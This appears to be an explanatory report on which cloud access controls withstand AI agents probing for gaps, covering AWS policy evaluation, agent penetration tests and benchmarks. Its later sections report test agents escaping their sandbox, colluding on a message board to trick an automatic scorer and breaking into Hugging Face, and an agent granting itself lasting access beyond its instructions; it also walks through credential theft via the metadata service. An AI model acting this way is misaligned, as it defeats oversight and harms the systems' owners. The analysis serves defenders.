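# Which conventional cloud security controls survive an AI agent that searches for gaps

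## How does a cloud decide whether to allow a request?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software from a provider that runs them in its data centres. The three largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The provider looks after the buildings and hardware, and the customer decides who may use what it rents. Customers do this with *controls*, which are settings and systems that prevent, limit or report unwanted actions. The conventional ones are access policies, organisation-wide limits, network conditions and audit logs. Engineers built them to stop human attackers and contain ordinary mistakes.

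An AI *agent* is a model that plans, uses tools, reads the results and continues until it reaches a goal or something stops it. It can test a control thousands of times at low cost and combine several small weaknesses into one attack path. Which controls withstand this depends first on how the cloud decides whether to allow a request. AWS has published its procedure step by step.

### Accounts, requests and identities

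A customer's files, databases and rented machines sit in an *account*. AWS describes an account as both a container for resources and the basic security boundary around them, so by default nobody in one account has access to anything in another. If a company keeps its test and production systems in separate accounts, someone has to deliberately grant any access between them. Larger customers group many accounts into an organisation.

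A *request* is a message that a person or program sends to the cloud provider's interface to start a machine, read a file, create a new user or take some other action. The provider either carries out the action or refuses. The web page, the command-line tool and a customer's own software all send requests to the same services, and AWS applies its access policies to all of them in the same way. According to AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, one decision engine evaluates every request, at a rate of more than 1.2 billion a second. The engine is part of IAM (identity and access management), the service that decides which identity may do what to which resource. A program already running inside a rented machine can read that machine's local files without sending AWS a request, so IAM does not control that access.

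A request contains most of the information AWS needs to decide whether to allow it. AWS's *How IAM works* lists the action, the resource, the sender and the sender's permissions, and circumstances such as the network address, the software in use and the time. AWS first checks who the sender is (authentication) and then whether that sender may perform the requested action (authorisation). A few services accept some requests from anonymous senders.

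An *identity* is a person, program or machine that can make requests. The simplest kind in AWS is a user with a password or a long-lived access key. A *role* is an identity with no permanent password or key, which others take on for a limited time. Each role has a *trust policy*, which determines who may take it on. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that whoever takes on a role temporarily gives up their own permissions and uses the role's instead. For example, a company might let an outside auditor take on a read-only role. One role can also take on another, which AWS calls *role chaining*. AWS limits each chained session to one hour, while an ordinary role session can last up to twelve.

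Taking on a role yields *temporary credentials*, which last from a few minutes to several hours. AWS no longer recognises them once they expire, according to its *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. Programs on a cloud machine get theirs from the *metadata service*, an address inside the machine that supplies credentials for the machine's role. Every application on the machine can obtain them, so developers need not store keys in their code, but an intruder who gets one program running there may obtain them too. AWS cannot revoke temporary credentials after issuing them, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, but it checks their permissions at every request. An administrator who suspects a theft can therefore remove the role's permissions. The stolen credentials then stay valid until they expire but no longer give any access.

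### The decision procedure

A policy is a document made up of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions on certain resources. If a statement includes a condition, it applies only when that condition is true. A *network condition* is a condition that depends on the network a request comes from.

AWS has nine types of policy. Two of them do most of the granting. An identity policy belongs to a user, group or role and lists what that identity may do. A resource policy belongs to a thing, such as a storage bucket, and lists who may do what to it. Four further types are ceilings:

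- A *permissions boundary* caps what one identity's own policies can grant it.
- A *session policy* caps what a role or a signed-in user can do during one temporary session.
- A *service control policy* (SCP) caps what identities can do across an organisation's accounts, or across part of them.
- A *resource control policy* (RCP) caps who can reach the organisation's resources, and for what.

A ceiling limits a user's permissions but doesn't grant any. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user named Shirley, whose boundary allows only storage, monitoring and virtual machine services. Her only identity policy allows her to create new users, which falls under none of those services. Because the two policies have no allowed action in common, Shirley can't do anything.

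AWS (2025) gives the order in which the engine works through these policies when the identity and the resource are in the same account:

1. **Default denial.** The engine starts from refusal. The root user, the all-powerful identity that comes with a new account, is the exception.
2. **Explicit denial.** The engine searches every policy that applies, of whatever type, for a deny statement that matches the request. One match settles the matter, whatever the other policies allow.
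3. **RCP.** If the organisation uses RCPs, they must allow the action.
4. **SCP.** If SCPs apply to the account, they must allow it too.
5. **Resource policy.** A grant here can be enough by itself, depending on whom it names.
6. **Identity policy.** Without a sufficient grant from the resource's side, an identity policy has to allow the action.
7. **Permissions boundary.** If the identity has one, it must include the action.
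8. **Session policy.** The same goes for a session policy, if whoever started the session supplied one.

A request refused at step 2 has been *explicitly* denied, because somebody wrote a rule against the action. Refusal at any later step is an *implicit* denial, which means only that, for some required policy type, no applicable policy allows the action.

The procedure translates into sets, and AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* itself uses the words union and intersection. Fix one identity and one set of circumstances. Let I be everything that identity policies allow, R everything that resource policies allow, B the permissions boundary, S the session policy, and D everything that any policy explicitly denies. SCP and RCP stand for what those policies allow. A ceiling that nobody has set counts as "everything". Then, within one account:

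**Allowed = [ (I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S ∩ SCP ∩ RCP ] \ D**

In words: take what either kind of granting policy allows, keep only what fits under every ceiling, and remove whatever any policy denies.

This version is slightly too strict, because of step 5. When a resource policy grants access to a role, the boundary and the session policy cap the grant, as the formula has it. When it names a user directly, or one particular session of a role, they do not. Writing R₁ for grants to the role and R₂ for grants straight to the user or session gives a closer version:

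**Allowed = [ ( ((I ∪ R₁) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R₂ ) ∩ SCP ∩ RCP ] \ D**

Leaving an action out of a boundary is weaker than explicitly denying it. In an AWS example, a user named Nikhil has a boundary that leaves out the service that stores passwords and other secrets. He can still read a secret if its resource policy grants access to him by name. The same boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs, so a resource policy that allows him access to the bucket has no effect. Some resources require more than the formula. A trust policy or the policy on an encryption key must itself allow access, even if an identity policy already does.

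Requests from one account to another face a stricter test. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes two evaluations, one in the account of the requester and one in the account that owns the resource, and both must end in an allow:

**Allowed across accounts = [ (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ SCP) ∩ (R ∩ RCP) ] \ D**

A request between accounts needs an allow from both I and R, whereas within an account one over-generous policy of either kind can open access. Requiring both protects less than it seems to against an outside attacker, who can open an AWS account and write its identity policies to allow the request. Only the resource owner's policies can then block it. RCPs strengthen the owner's side because AWS applies them to requests for the organisation's resources whether or not the requester belongs to the organisation.

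### How far the formula can be trusted

Even the corrected formula simplifies. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, built a mathematical model of the engine and explained why nobody can get the right answer by checking each policy separately and combining the results. In their example a role named Ace, in account 111, wants to fetch a file from a bucket in account 222. Suppose the bucket's policy grants access to account 111 as a whole. If Ace has no identity policy, AWS refuses. If Ace has an identity policy that allows the fetch but the bucket has no policy, AWS refuses again. With both policies in place AWS allows the request, although the bucket's policy nowhere mentions Ace. A program that compares "Ace" with "account 111" finds no match and gets this last case wrong. The rule that gets it right, once the engine has ruled out any explicit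 denial, is:

**trusted ∧ (trusting ∨ delegated)**

Here "trusted" means that Ace's identity policy allows the request. "Trusting" means that the bucket's policy allows Ace by name, and "delegated" means that the bucket's policy allows Ace's account, whose administrators can pass the access on. So R in the set formula has to include whatever an identity receives by delegation, which can take several steps.

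Barnett and colleagues then ran about 1,500 combinations of policies through their model, the real engine and a program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. The model and the engine agreed every time. The program based on the documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS changed its documentation as a result. One edge case involved a clause that exempts named identities from a denial. AWS now warns customers that the exemption fails for any user or role with a permissions boundary, so they are denied anyway. This edge case locks people out rather than letting them in. But if AWS's own description had gaps, customers who work out permissions by hand will probably make mistakes too.

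*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how AWS spent four years rewriting its authorization engine in a programming language that supports mathematical proof. The specification of the core function takes three lines: if a deny statement matches, return an explicit denial; otherwise, if an allow statement matches, return an allow; otherwise, return an implicit denial. AWS proved 52 properties of the full specification, including that a matching denial always overrides an allow, and proved that the working code conforms to the specification. Before launching the new engine in 2024, AWS ran it alongside the old one until the two agreed on 10¹⁵ real requests. AWS acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions about underlying components, such as compilers and processors. The proof also covers only the engine, which will still correctly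 apply a customer's policy that allows too much.

The engine's decision depends on the policies and the request. If an agent repeats a refused request ten thousand times, the engine should refuse it every time unless somebody changes a policy in the meantime. To get a different decision itself, the agent has to change the action, the resource, the identity it uses, the network it connects from, or the policies.

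### A worked example

For example, a contractor has a user identity in a company's AWS account. The contractor's identity policy allows four actions on a folder of reports: read, write, delete and share. A condition on the write permission limits it to requests from the company's network. The permissions boundary includes read, write and share, but not delete. An SCP denies share throughout the organisation. The folder has no resource policy, and no session policy or RCP applies.

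The contractor now works from a café. The condition on writing is false, so the write statement has no effect and the identity policy allows {read, delete, share}. Of these, the boundary permits only {read, share}. The SCP denies share, which leaves {read}.

The condition is true when the request comes from the company's network, so the identity policy allows all four actions. The boundary reduces them to {read, write, share}, and the SCP reduces them further to {read, write}. The same person with the same password can therefore write from the company's network but not from the other location, even though no administrator has changed a setting.

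A resource policy can override some of these limits but not others. Suppose a colleague adds one to the folder that grants the contractor, by name, the right to delete and share. The contractor can now delete, even from the café, because the boundary only omitted deletion and didn't explicitly deny it. Sharing is still blocked because the SCP explicitly denies it. An administrator who checked only the contractor's own policies and boundary would see no change.

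### The nearest equivalents in Azure and Google Cloud

Azure and Google Cloud also deny requests by default, and in both an applicable denial overrides a grant. They divide access control differently, though, and several of the matches below are approximate.

| AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Subscription | Project |
| Identity policy | Role assignment | Allow policy |
| Role for programs and machines | Managed identity | Service account |
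| Permissions boundary | No close equivalent | Principal access boundary policy |
| SCP | Azure Policy with a deny effect | Deny policy; organisation policy |
| RCP | Azure Policy, in part | VPC Service Controls |
| Audit log (CloudTrail) | Activity log | Cloud Audit Logs |

Google attaches allow policies to projects and resources, not to identities. Its principal access boundary limits which resources an identity can reach, while the AWS boundary can also limit individual actions. Azure Policy mainly checks how customers configure their resources, so it covers only part of what an SCP can forbid.

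### Preventive controls, detective controls and survival

Every limit in the worked example is a *preventive control*, which refuses an action when it is requested. A *detective control* allows the action and records or reports it. The basic detective control is the *audit log*, the provider's record of who requested what, when and from where. Customers build alerts from it. Unlike a preventive control, which works even if nobody is watching, a detective control helps only if the record is complete and somebody acts on it in time. An intrusion that takes minutes leaves little time to act.

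A control *survives* if it still denies, limits or reports an action after the agent has tried what its access lets it try. Suppose an agent has obtained the contractor's credentials and wants to delete the reports. The boundary blocks the deletion, but the agent finds that the contractor can also take on a role that has no boundary, and uses that role to delete them. The boundary did not survive, even though it worked as designed and the engine applied every policy correctly. The SCP against sharing is more likely to survive because it covers every user and role in the account, though AWS exempts the organisation's management account from SCPs. Even when a preventive control fails, a detective control can survive if the log records the deletion and the agent cannot alter or switch off the log.

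Controls in cases like this usually fail because of a *misconfiguration*, a setting that gives more access than its owner intended. *Privilege escalation* is using the access one has to gain access one was not meant to have. It can happen without a misconfiguration, when permissions that look harmless individually combine. In an example in AWS's guide to boundaries, an administrator lets a colleague who has no access to stored files create users. The colleague can create a user who does have that access, and AWS remarks that the administrator has in effect trusted the colleague with the files.

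### Why an agent differs from a scanner or a human tester

Companies have long tested their own accounts, mostly with scanners, which are programs that compare settings with a list of known faults. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) reports that scanners find explicit problems, such as over-generous policies, unused credentials and missing second factors at sign-in, but frequently cannot model a chain of several steps that leads to higher privileges. Nguyen and colleagues were presenting their own tool, so they had a reason to stress this gap, but the complaint fits the procedure above, because a fault that arises only from the interaction of five or six policies is not visible in any one of them. Defenders also have better tools than scanners. The model that Barnett and colleagues built computes the combined effect of many policies, with a median response time of 182 milliseconds, and Amazon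 uses it internally to list everyone who could reach certain sensitive data. It analyzes only policies, so it cannot detect a password that somebody left in a text file.

Human testers can read an error message, form a guess and try something else based on it. But their time is expensive, so a company hires a few of them for a limited period, and they have to choose which leads to drop.

An agent can do the tester's kind of work at closer to the scanner's price, partly because refusals are informative. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, the message usually identifies the requester, the action and the resource, and in many cases also whether the denial was explicit or implicit and which type of policy caused it. In January 2026 AWS (2026) announced that messages would also identify the exact policy behind an explicit denial. Amazon's storage service S3 followed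 on 13 August 2026, according to Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed*.

If the contractor in the café tried to share the data, the message would report an explicit denial in an SCP and identify the policy. For deletion, it would report that no permissions boundary allows the action. For writing, it would report that no identity policy allows the action, with no hint that the network is the reason. Each refusal points to a different layer, so anyone who reads the messages learns where another attempt is hopeless and where a different identity might succeed.

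AWS added the policy's identifier to access denied messages to help developers find faults faster. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* explains that the identifier appears only when the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy, and that the message never includes the policy's contents. Reading the contents requires a separate permission. When several types of policy deny the same request, the message mentions only one of them. An outsider therefore learns little from the message, but an agent with an identity inside the organisation learns more, and it can look up the rest if that identity may also read policies.

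A human tester who is blocked by an explicit denial in a service control policy (SCP) will often move on to something more promising. Each attempt takes an agent little effort, so it can repeat the request with every identity it can reach, every resource it can list and every region where the customer has machines, and record every result. If a control held because nobody had the patience to look for its one exception, it loses that protection against an agent.

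The last difference is that an agent can combine findings from different systems. A key in a code repository, a wiki page that names a storage bucket, and a role with a loose trust policy may each rate as a minor problem, and three teams may be responsible for them. A scanner for cloud settings finds only the role, but an agent with access to all three can use them together in one session. By design, the decision engine checks each request against the policies without considering earlier requests, so it can't stop a chain of requests in which every step is allowed. Detective controls have to recognise that the steps belong together.

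## What have AI agents found when tested against cloud accounts?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, let AI agents attack its own AWS platform, and one model combined five steps into a path to other users' data. Other groups have tested agents on a Google Cloud environment with planted weaknesses and on prepared cloud challenges, and AISI has also tested them on a simulated company network. Finding the path through AISI's platform cost under £150, yet the best agent in a benchmark by the security company Wiz solved only 8 of 20 cloud challenges. Both results can be right because the tests differ so much in design.

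### A five-step path through a working platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on the institute's research and development platform. The target was a staging version, a separate installation with no real data and nothing planted for the agents to find. Its detection systems and defences were identical to those in production, and the findings applied there too.

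The attacker in this exercise started with a researcher's command-line access to a developer's virtual machine. This leaves out the initial break-in, but it is a reasonable model of the access available through a stolen password, to a dishonest employee or to an AI agent that a researcher runs on the platform. The attacker's goal was to gain extra permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

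AISI tried a range of frontier models in three ways. The quickest to set up was code review, in which staff asked a commercial coding agent to do a security review of the platform's private source code. For autonomous probing, staff built an agent with Inspect, AISI's own testing software, and told it to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. In supervised attacks, a security researcher worked with a coding agent, approving each action before it ran and following the best leads by hand while the model kept listing what it could see.

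Autonomous probing and supervised attacks both uncovered a misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users from one another. An ordinary user could exploit it to gain privileges and reach other people's workloads and data, without the victims clicking on anything. The path took five independent steps. One model found it for under £150 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and the whole project's tokens cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

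This is strong evidence that an agent can find a real, previously unknown chain of weaknesses in a cloud environment that competent people built and defended. It is weaker evidence about any particular control, because AISI has fixed the misconfiguration but has not published the five steps. Outsiders can't tell whether the agent exploited a trust policy, an overly permissive role or a network rule. The £150 excludes the salaries of the engineers who built the agent and checked its results. AISI thinks the agent could have found more with a larger token budget.

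### Why reading the code produced so much noise

Code review took AISI the least effort to start but the most staff time overall. It produced the most reports that the models rated "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer who knew the platform then reviewed these reports and found that many issues were less serious than the model's rating, or not exploitable at all. Some reports described trade-offs AISI had made deliberately. Others described weaknesses that another part of the code, which the model had not checked, already handled.

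This is unsurprising given the decision procedure described earlier, because a source code file may show only one of the policies that determine whether a request is allowed. An agent inside the environment can send the request and see whether it is allowed.

A companion study shows the same problem on a larger scale. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly hackathons, run with AISI's help, in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan their public code. In a month the teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were critical and would have let an attacker bypass a login, expose data or run code remotely. The organisations have fixed all the critical ones, and the centre found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

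The teams put much of their ingenuity into filtering findings. One team ran each repository through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models combine the separate results into attack paths. The centre concluded that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them.

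The study did not test cloud accounts, and not all of its 407 findings would have let an attacker in, because other controls already covered some of them. It is still relevant because flaws in code can give an attacker a route into a cloud account. In one critical case, an outsider could have run code on the machine that automatically processes changes to a key government service, and possibly extracted the secrets available there. Such machines often hold credentials for the accounts they deploy to.

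### What Zealot did when Google Cloud refused

In April 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a test on Google Cloud that gives more detail about individual steps. Its system, Zealot, has a supervising agent and three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud services. The supervisor records every credential and discovery and chooses which specialist acts next. Each specialist receives only the instruction the supervisor prepares for it.

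Unit 42 ran Zealot in an isolated environment with planted weaknesses. Unit 42 told Zealot only that it was on a machine in Google Cloud and should extract sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

Zealot found a second network connected to its own and a machine there running a web application with a planted flaw. The flaw let it make the application send requests on its behalf, which it used to fetch credentials from the metadata service. They belonged to a service account (roughly Google's version of a role) with much broader permissions than the one it already had. Zealot used the credentials to list the available datasets and chose one with "production" in its label.

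Google Cloud blocked Zealot from reading the dataset. Zealot then copied the data into new storage using another method that the account's permissions allowed. The account couldn't read the copy either, so Zealot changed the new storage's access rules to give itself access and took the data.

Unit 42's own test gives reason to doubt its advice that breaking any single link in such a chain stalls the whole operation. The restriction on reading the dataset did break a link, but the agent used the same credentials to copy the data and then rewrite the access rules on the copy. The restriction worked as designed but did not survive, in the sense used here. If the account had been unable to change access rules, Zealot would have needed yet another route. We don't know whether it would have found one, because Unit 42 reports no run in which it removed one of the weaknesses.

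Zealot's network specialist agent would often exhaustively scan an address that looked interesting, although a human observer could see at once that it was irrelevant. In several cases the agents got stuck in a loop until a person stepped in. At other times Zealot did more than it was instructed to. After taking over one machine, it gave itself a lasting way back in. A defender who revoked only the stolen credentials would have left that access in place.

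The test shows that an agent, with occasional help, can get from a foothold to the data when the weaknesses are there. It doesn't show how often an agent would succeed, because Unit 42 describes one successful attack chain and gives no success rate. Unit 42 also does not disclose which models it used.

### How often do agents succeed?

Wiz, which sells cloud security products, describes the original run of its benchmark in *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*. In that run, 25 pairings of an agent program with a model attempted 257 challenges, only 20 of which concerned the cloud. The cloud challenges covered AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An agent solved one by exploiting a misconfiguration to retrieve hidden text called a flag. *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, also from Wiz, says each pairing had three attempts at every challenge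 and needed one success. This scoring rule is suitable because an attacker also needs to succeed only once.

By the end of August 2026 the leaderboard, Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, had grown to 35 pairings of a model with an agent program. Their cloud scores ranged from 0% to 40%, with a median of 20%, or four of the 20 challenges. The best scores in the other categories were higher, at 49% for finding vulnerable code, 52% for attacking websites and 90% for attacking APIs. The table shows how many cloud challenges some of the models solved with each agent program.

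| Model | Gemini CLI | Claude Code | OpenCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 6 | 3 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | – |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved eight of the 20 challenges with one program and three with another. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre likewise found that the choice of model mattered less than how a team used it. Each score in this table therefore measures a model and a program together, and a better program might raise the score without any change to the model. Small gaps mean little with only 20 challenges. Claude Opus 4.8 solved six with Claude Code, one fewer than the older Opus 4.6, but that is no evidence that the newer model is worse.

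After the original run, Wiz concluded that cloud exploitation was still out of reach for AI agents. AISI's result contradicts that as a general claim. One likely reason for the difference is that the agents in Wiz's test spent little time on each challenge. Wiz set no time limit, but the average run across all categories lasted between 2.4 and 9.2 minutes depending on the pairing, so the agents finished or gave up early. Another likely reason is that a Wiz challenge has one particular flag to reach, whereas an agent on a real platform can succeed by finding any serious weakness. The models have also changed since the original run, and the August leaderboard includes nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.8.

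Benchmarks of this kind can also overestimate what agents can do in reality. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, they warn that flag-capturing contests tend to produce such overestimates. Some models have already seen the answers. In one benchmark in the survey, 71 cases of memorisation were detected, and success fell by 29% once the benchmark's designers removed them.

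*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published in December 2026, reports on a November test of how far the newest models can get when they have hours to work. The test used a simulated company network, not a cloud account. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

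OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

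The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Zero Energy is good evidence that agents now have the patience and skill to find routes nobody planted. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) did not set out to test whether they would do equally well against cloud access policies.

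### Would anybody have noticed?

AISI's cloud exercise is the only one of these tests that compares detection products. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on each machine, correctly identified some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal. It flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials (that is, to obtain another identity's access) and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

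So one detective control failed and another at least partly survived against the same activity. The better product caught a pattern left by low-effort repetition, which a careful attacker would try to avoid and a more patient agent might leave less of. AISI doesn't say whether the alerts covered the five-step path itself, or whether anybody could have acted on them before the agent reached the data.

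Unit 42 lists eight kinds of alert that products from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, raise on behaviour like Zealot's. They include alerts for unusual use of the metadata service, attempts to impersonate a service account and copying data to an outside project. These are sensible places to look, and they match the chain closely. But Palo Alto Networks sells the products, and Unit 42 does not report how long each alert takes to appear or how many false alarms the same rules cause on an ordinary day.

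False alarms can keep defenders from noticing an attack, as an exercise with human attackers shows. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of two simulated attacks that it had run at the same time, with the same methods, on two critical infrastructure operators. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one organisation's staff caught the first malicious program and disconnected the infected machines within 20 minutes, in one case within two. The other organisation's team missed the real alerts among thousands of false ones and never reacted. The attackers still took control of the Windows network at both organisations. Active defenders would probably have made Zero Energy slower and more expensive for the models, but they might not have stopped them.

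In the CISA exercise, the attackers found AWS access keys with no expiration date on one of the company networks. An agent that can take over a company network may find similar credentials and use them to enter a cloud account without having to defeat any cloud control.

### How much weight each design can bear

| Test | Target | Weaknesses | Starting point | Defenders | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
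| AISI, cloud study | Staging version of its AWS platform | Real | A researcher's access | Alerting products, no reported response | The platform's owner |
| Government Cyber Coordination Centre | Public code | Real | The code itself | Not applicable | The code's owners |
| Unit 42, Zealot | Isolated Google Cloud environment | Planted | A machine inside it | No reported response | A seller of detection products |
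| Wiz | 20 cloud challenges | Planted, based on real cases | An isolated container with cloud tools | None | A seller of cloud security |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Simulated company network | None planted | Extra access through a setup error | None | A government institute |

Tests like Zealot's use planted weaknesses, which guarantee that a path exists. They can show whether an agent is able to follow such a path, but not how many real accounts contain one. Unit 42 states that most cloud environments have the weaknesses it planted. That may well be true, but the test isn't evidence for it, and the company earns money from customers who believe it.

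AISI's cloud study avoids both problems, which makes it the most informative of the five for a cloud customer, but it covers only one platform. Organisations that run the same exercise and find nothing also have less reason to publish, so the public record probably overstates how often agents succeed.

In both AISI's cloud study and Zealot, the agent started inside the environment. The results are therefore relevant to what happens when an agent already holds one valid identity and tries to gain a more privileged one. Neither test measured how well the outer controls block strangers.

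### Nobody has published a test of one control at a time

A company can directly test whether a network condition or a service control policy would survive an agent by making two copies of an account that differ only in that control. It would then run the same agent with the same identity many times in each copy and compare how often it succeeds. None of the tests above made this comparison, and no other public test of a cloud account appears to have made it.

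Researchers have mostly studied other questions. He and colleagues note that most benchmarks record only whether the agent reached its goal, which hides the controls that blocked it along the way. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, another survey from 2026, treats privilege escalation as something that happens on a single compromised machine, and its examples are agents that try to gain higher permissions within Linux. That kind of problem does not involve roles, trust policies or organisation-wide limits.

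PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, is the closest to a single-control test in the survey by He and colleagues. Some of its tasks place a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, in front of the target, and every agent scored zero on those tasks. This is encouraging for a preventive control, but the firewall protects a web application and does not decide who may use a cloud account. The agents were also at least a year older than the ones that solved Zero Energy.

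A proper test would need a fair number of runs, because the same agent may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an agent fails in all of n independent runs, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

After three failures in a row, an agent's true success rate could still be as high as 63%, and after 12 it could be as high as 22%. Bringing that limit down to 5% takes 59 failures in a row. An agent with a 5% chance per run still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs.

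It cost £150 for AISI's model to find its path. At that rate, 59 runs would cost about £8,900, and another 59 with the control switched off would double the total. Failed runs might cost more, because an agent that finds nothing can keep going until its budget is gone. The total would still be small for a cloud provider or a large customer.

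## Which controls held when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident has no comparison runs, so it can't isolate the effect of a single control any better than the tests above. But it happened on production systems, and both companies have described which requests their controls blocked and which they allowed.

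### Seven hundred agents looking for test answers

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. It left out the safeguards that its public products use because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents given tasks like these often looked for another way to get the answer.

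Each agent ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. About 1,200 agents still helped each other cheat through an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent accounted for most of the activity, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%.

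Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated from 9 to 13 July, and published a technical timeline on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The agents were most active on Saturday 11 July, when they entered the production systems and took 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

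Much of the detail below comes from Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which quotes the timeline at length. Delinea sells credential and access management products, and it interprets the incident as a failure in that area. Its counts are still useful. It places only 271 of the 17,600 actions, or 1.5%, in the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems.

The agents got in by uploading datasets to Hugging Face, whose servers process what users upload. Two flaws in the processing software let the agents first read files on a production *worker*, one of the programs that do this processing, and then run their own code there. Hugging Face has closed both flaws. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that after that, nearly every step used a credential the systems were built to accept or a permission somebody had already granted. The rest of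 the incident therefore mainly tested access controls.

### The cloud account refused changes

The worker ran on a rented machine that had a role in Hugging Face's cloud account. The agents obtained the role's temporary credentials and tried to find out what the credentials allowed. According to Delinea, the role's policy blocked every call that would have changed something in the account.

The agents sent the destructive calls as dry runs, which simulate an action without carrying it out. A refused dry run is fair evidence about the policy, since a real call would presumably have been refused too. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the agents had wanted to do damage, because they were looking for test answers. Delinea describes them as mapping what the role could do without pressing further.

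The refusals are also evidence about only one role. OpenAI says its agents took credentials for several public cloud environments from Hugging Face over the following two days. A tight policy on the machine role could not limit what those credentials allowed.

A GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a machine's temporary credentials to identify itself to the cluster, the group of machines that Hugging Face ran with Kubernetes. The cluster let it read details of that machine and the program on it, but correctly denied it broader listings and access to stored secrets. This did not protect the secrets for long, because other agents had obtained identities with more rights and used them to read the secrets. The contractor's boundary in the earlier example failed in the same way.

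Hugging Face's systems also refused 84 operations on its credential store and cluster keys, and Delinea lists these protections among the controls that held. The agents still took a large number of credentials, because many of Hugging Face's keys were readable elsewhere.

### The main database stayed out of reach

Hugging Face's main production database accepted connections only from permitted addresses over a private link. The agents tried to connect twice, and both attempts timed out. OpenAI's list of events includes the theft of production database credentials on 12 July. If any of them were for the main database, the network restrictions stopped agents that already had a valid password.

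A smaller internal database had no such protection. Its password never expired and was stored in the worker's settings, where the agents had read it. They logged in six minutes after taking full control of a machine. Hugging Face found no changes from those machines in the database's audit log and no bulk copying in its network records.

The private link and address list held against the agents' two attempts to connect to the main database, but the agents probably could have tried more. They made thousands of attempts at other things. They also gained access to parts of Hugging Face's internal network, and Delinea mentions no further attempt on the database from there.

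### A blocked address that the agents reached from inside

Early on, the agents asked the dataset-processing software to fetch data from the metadata service, which supplies a machine's credentials. The software had a list of permitted addresses and rejected all of these requests.

The agents then stopped asking it to fetch things over the network and had it read the worker's local files, which the list did not cover. Once they could run their own code on the worker, they contacted the metadata service directly and got the machine's credentials.

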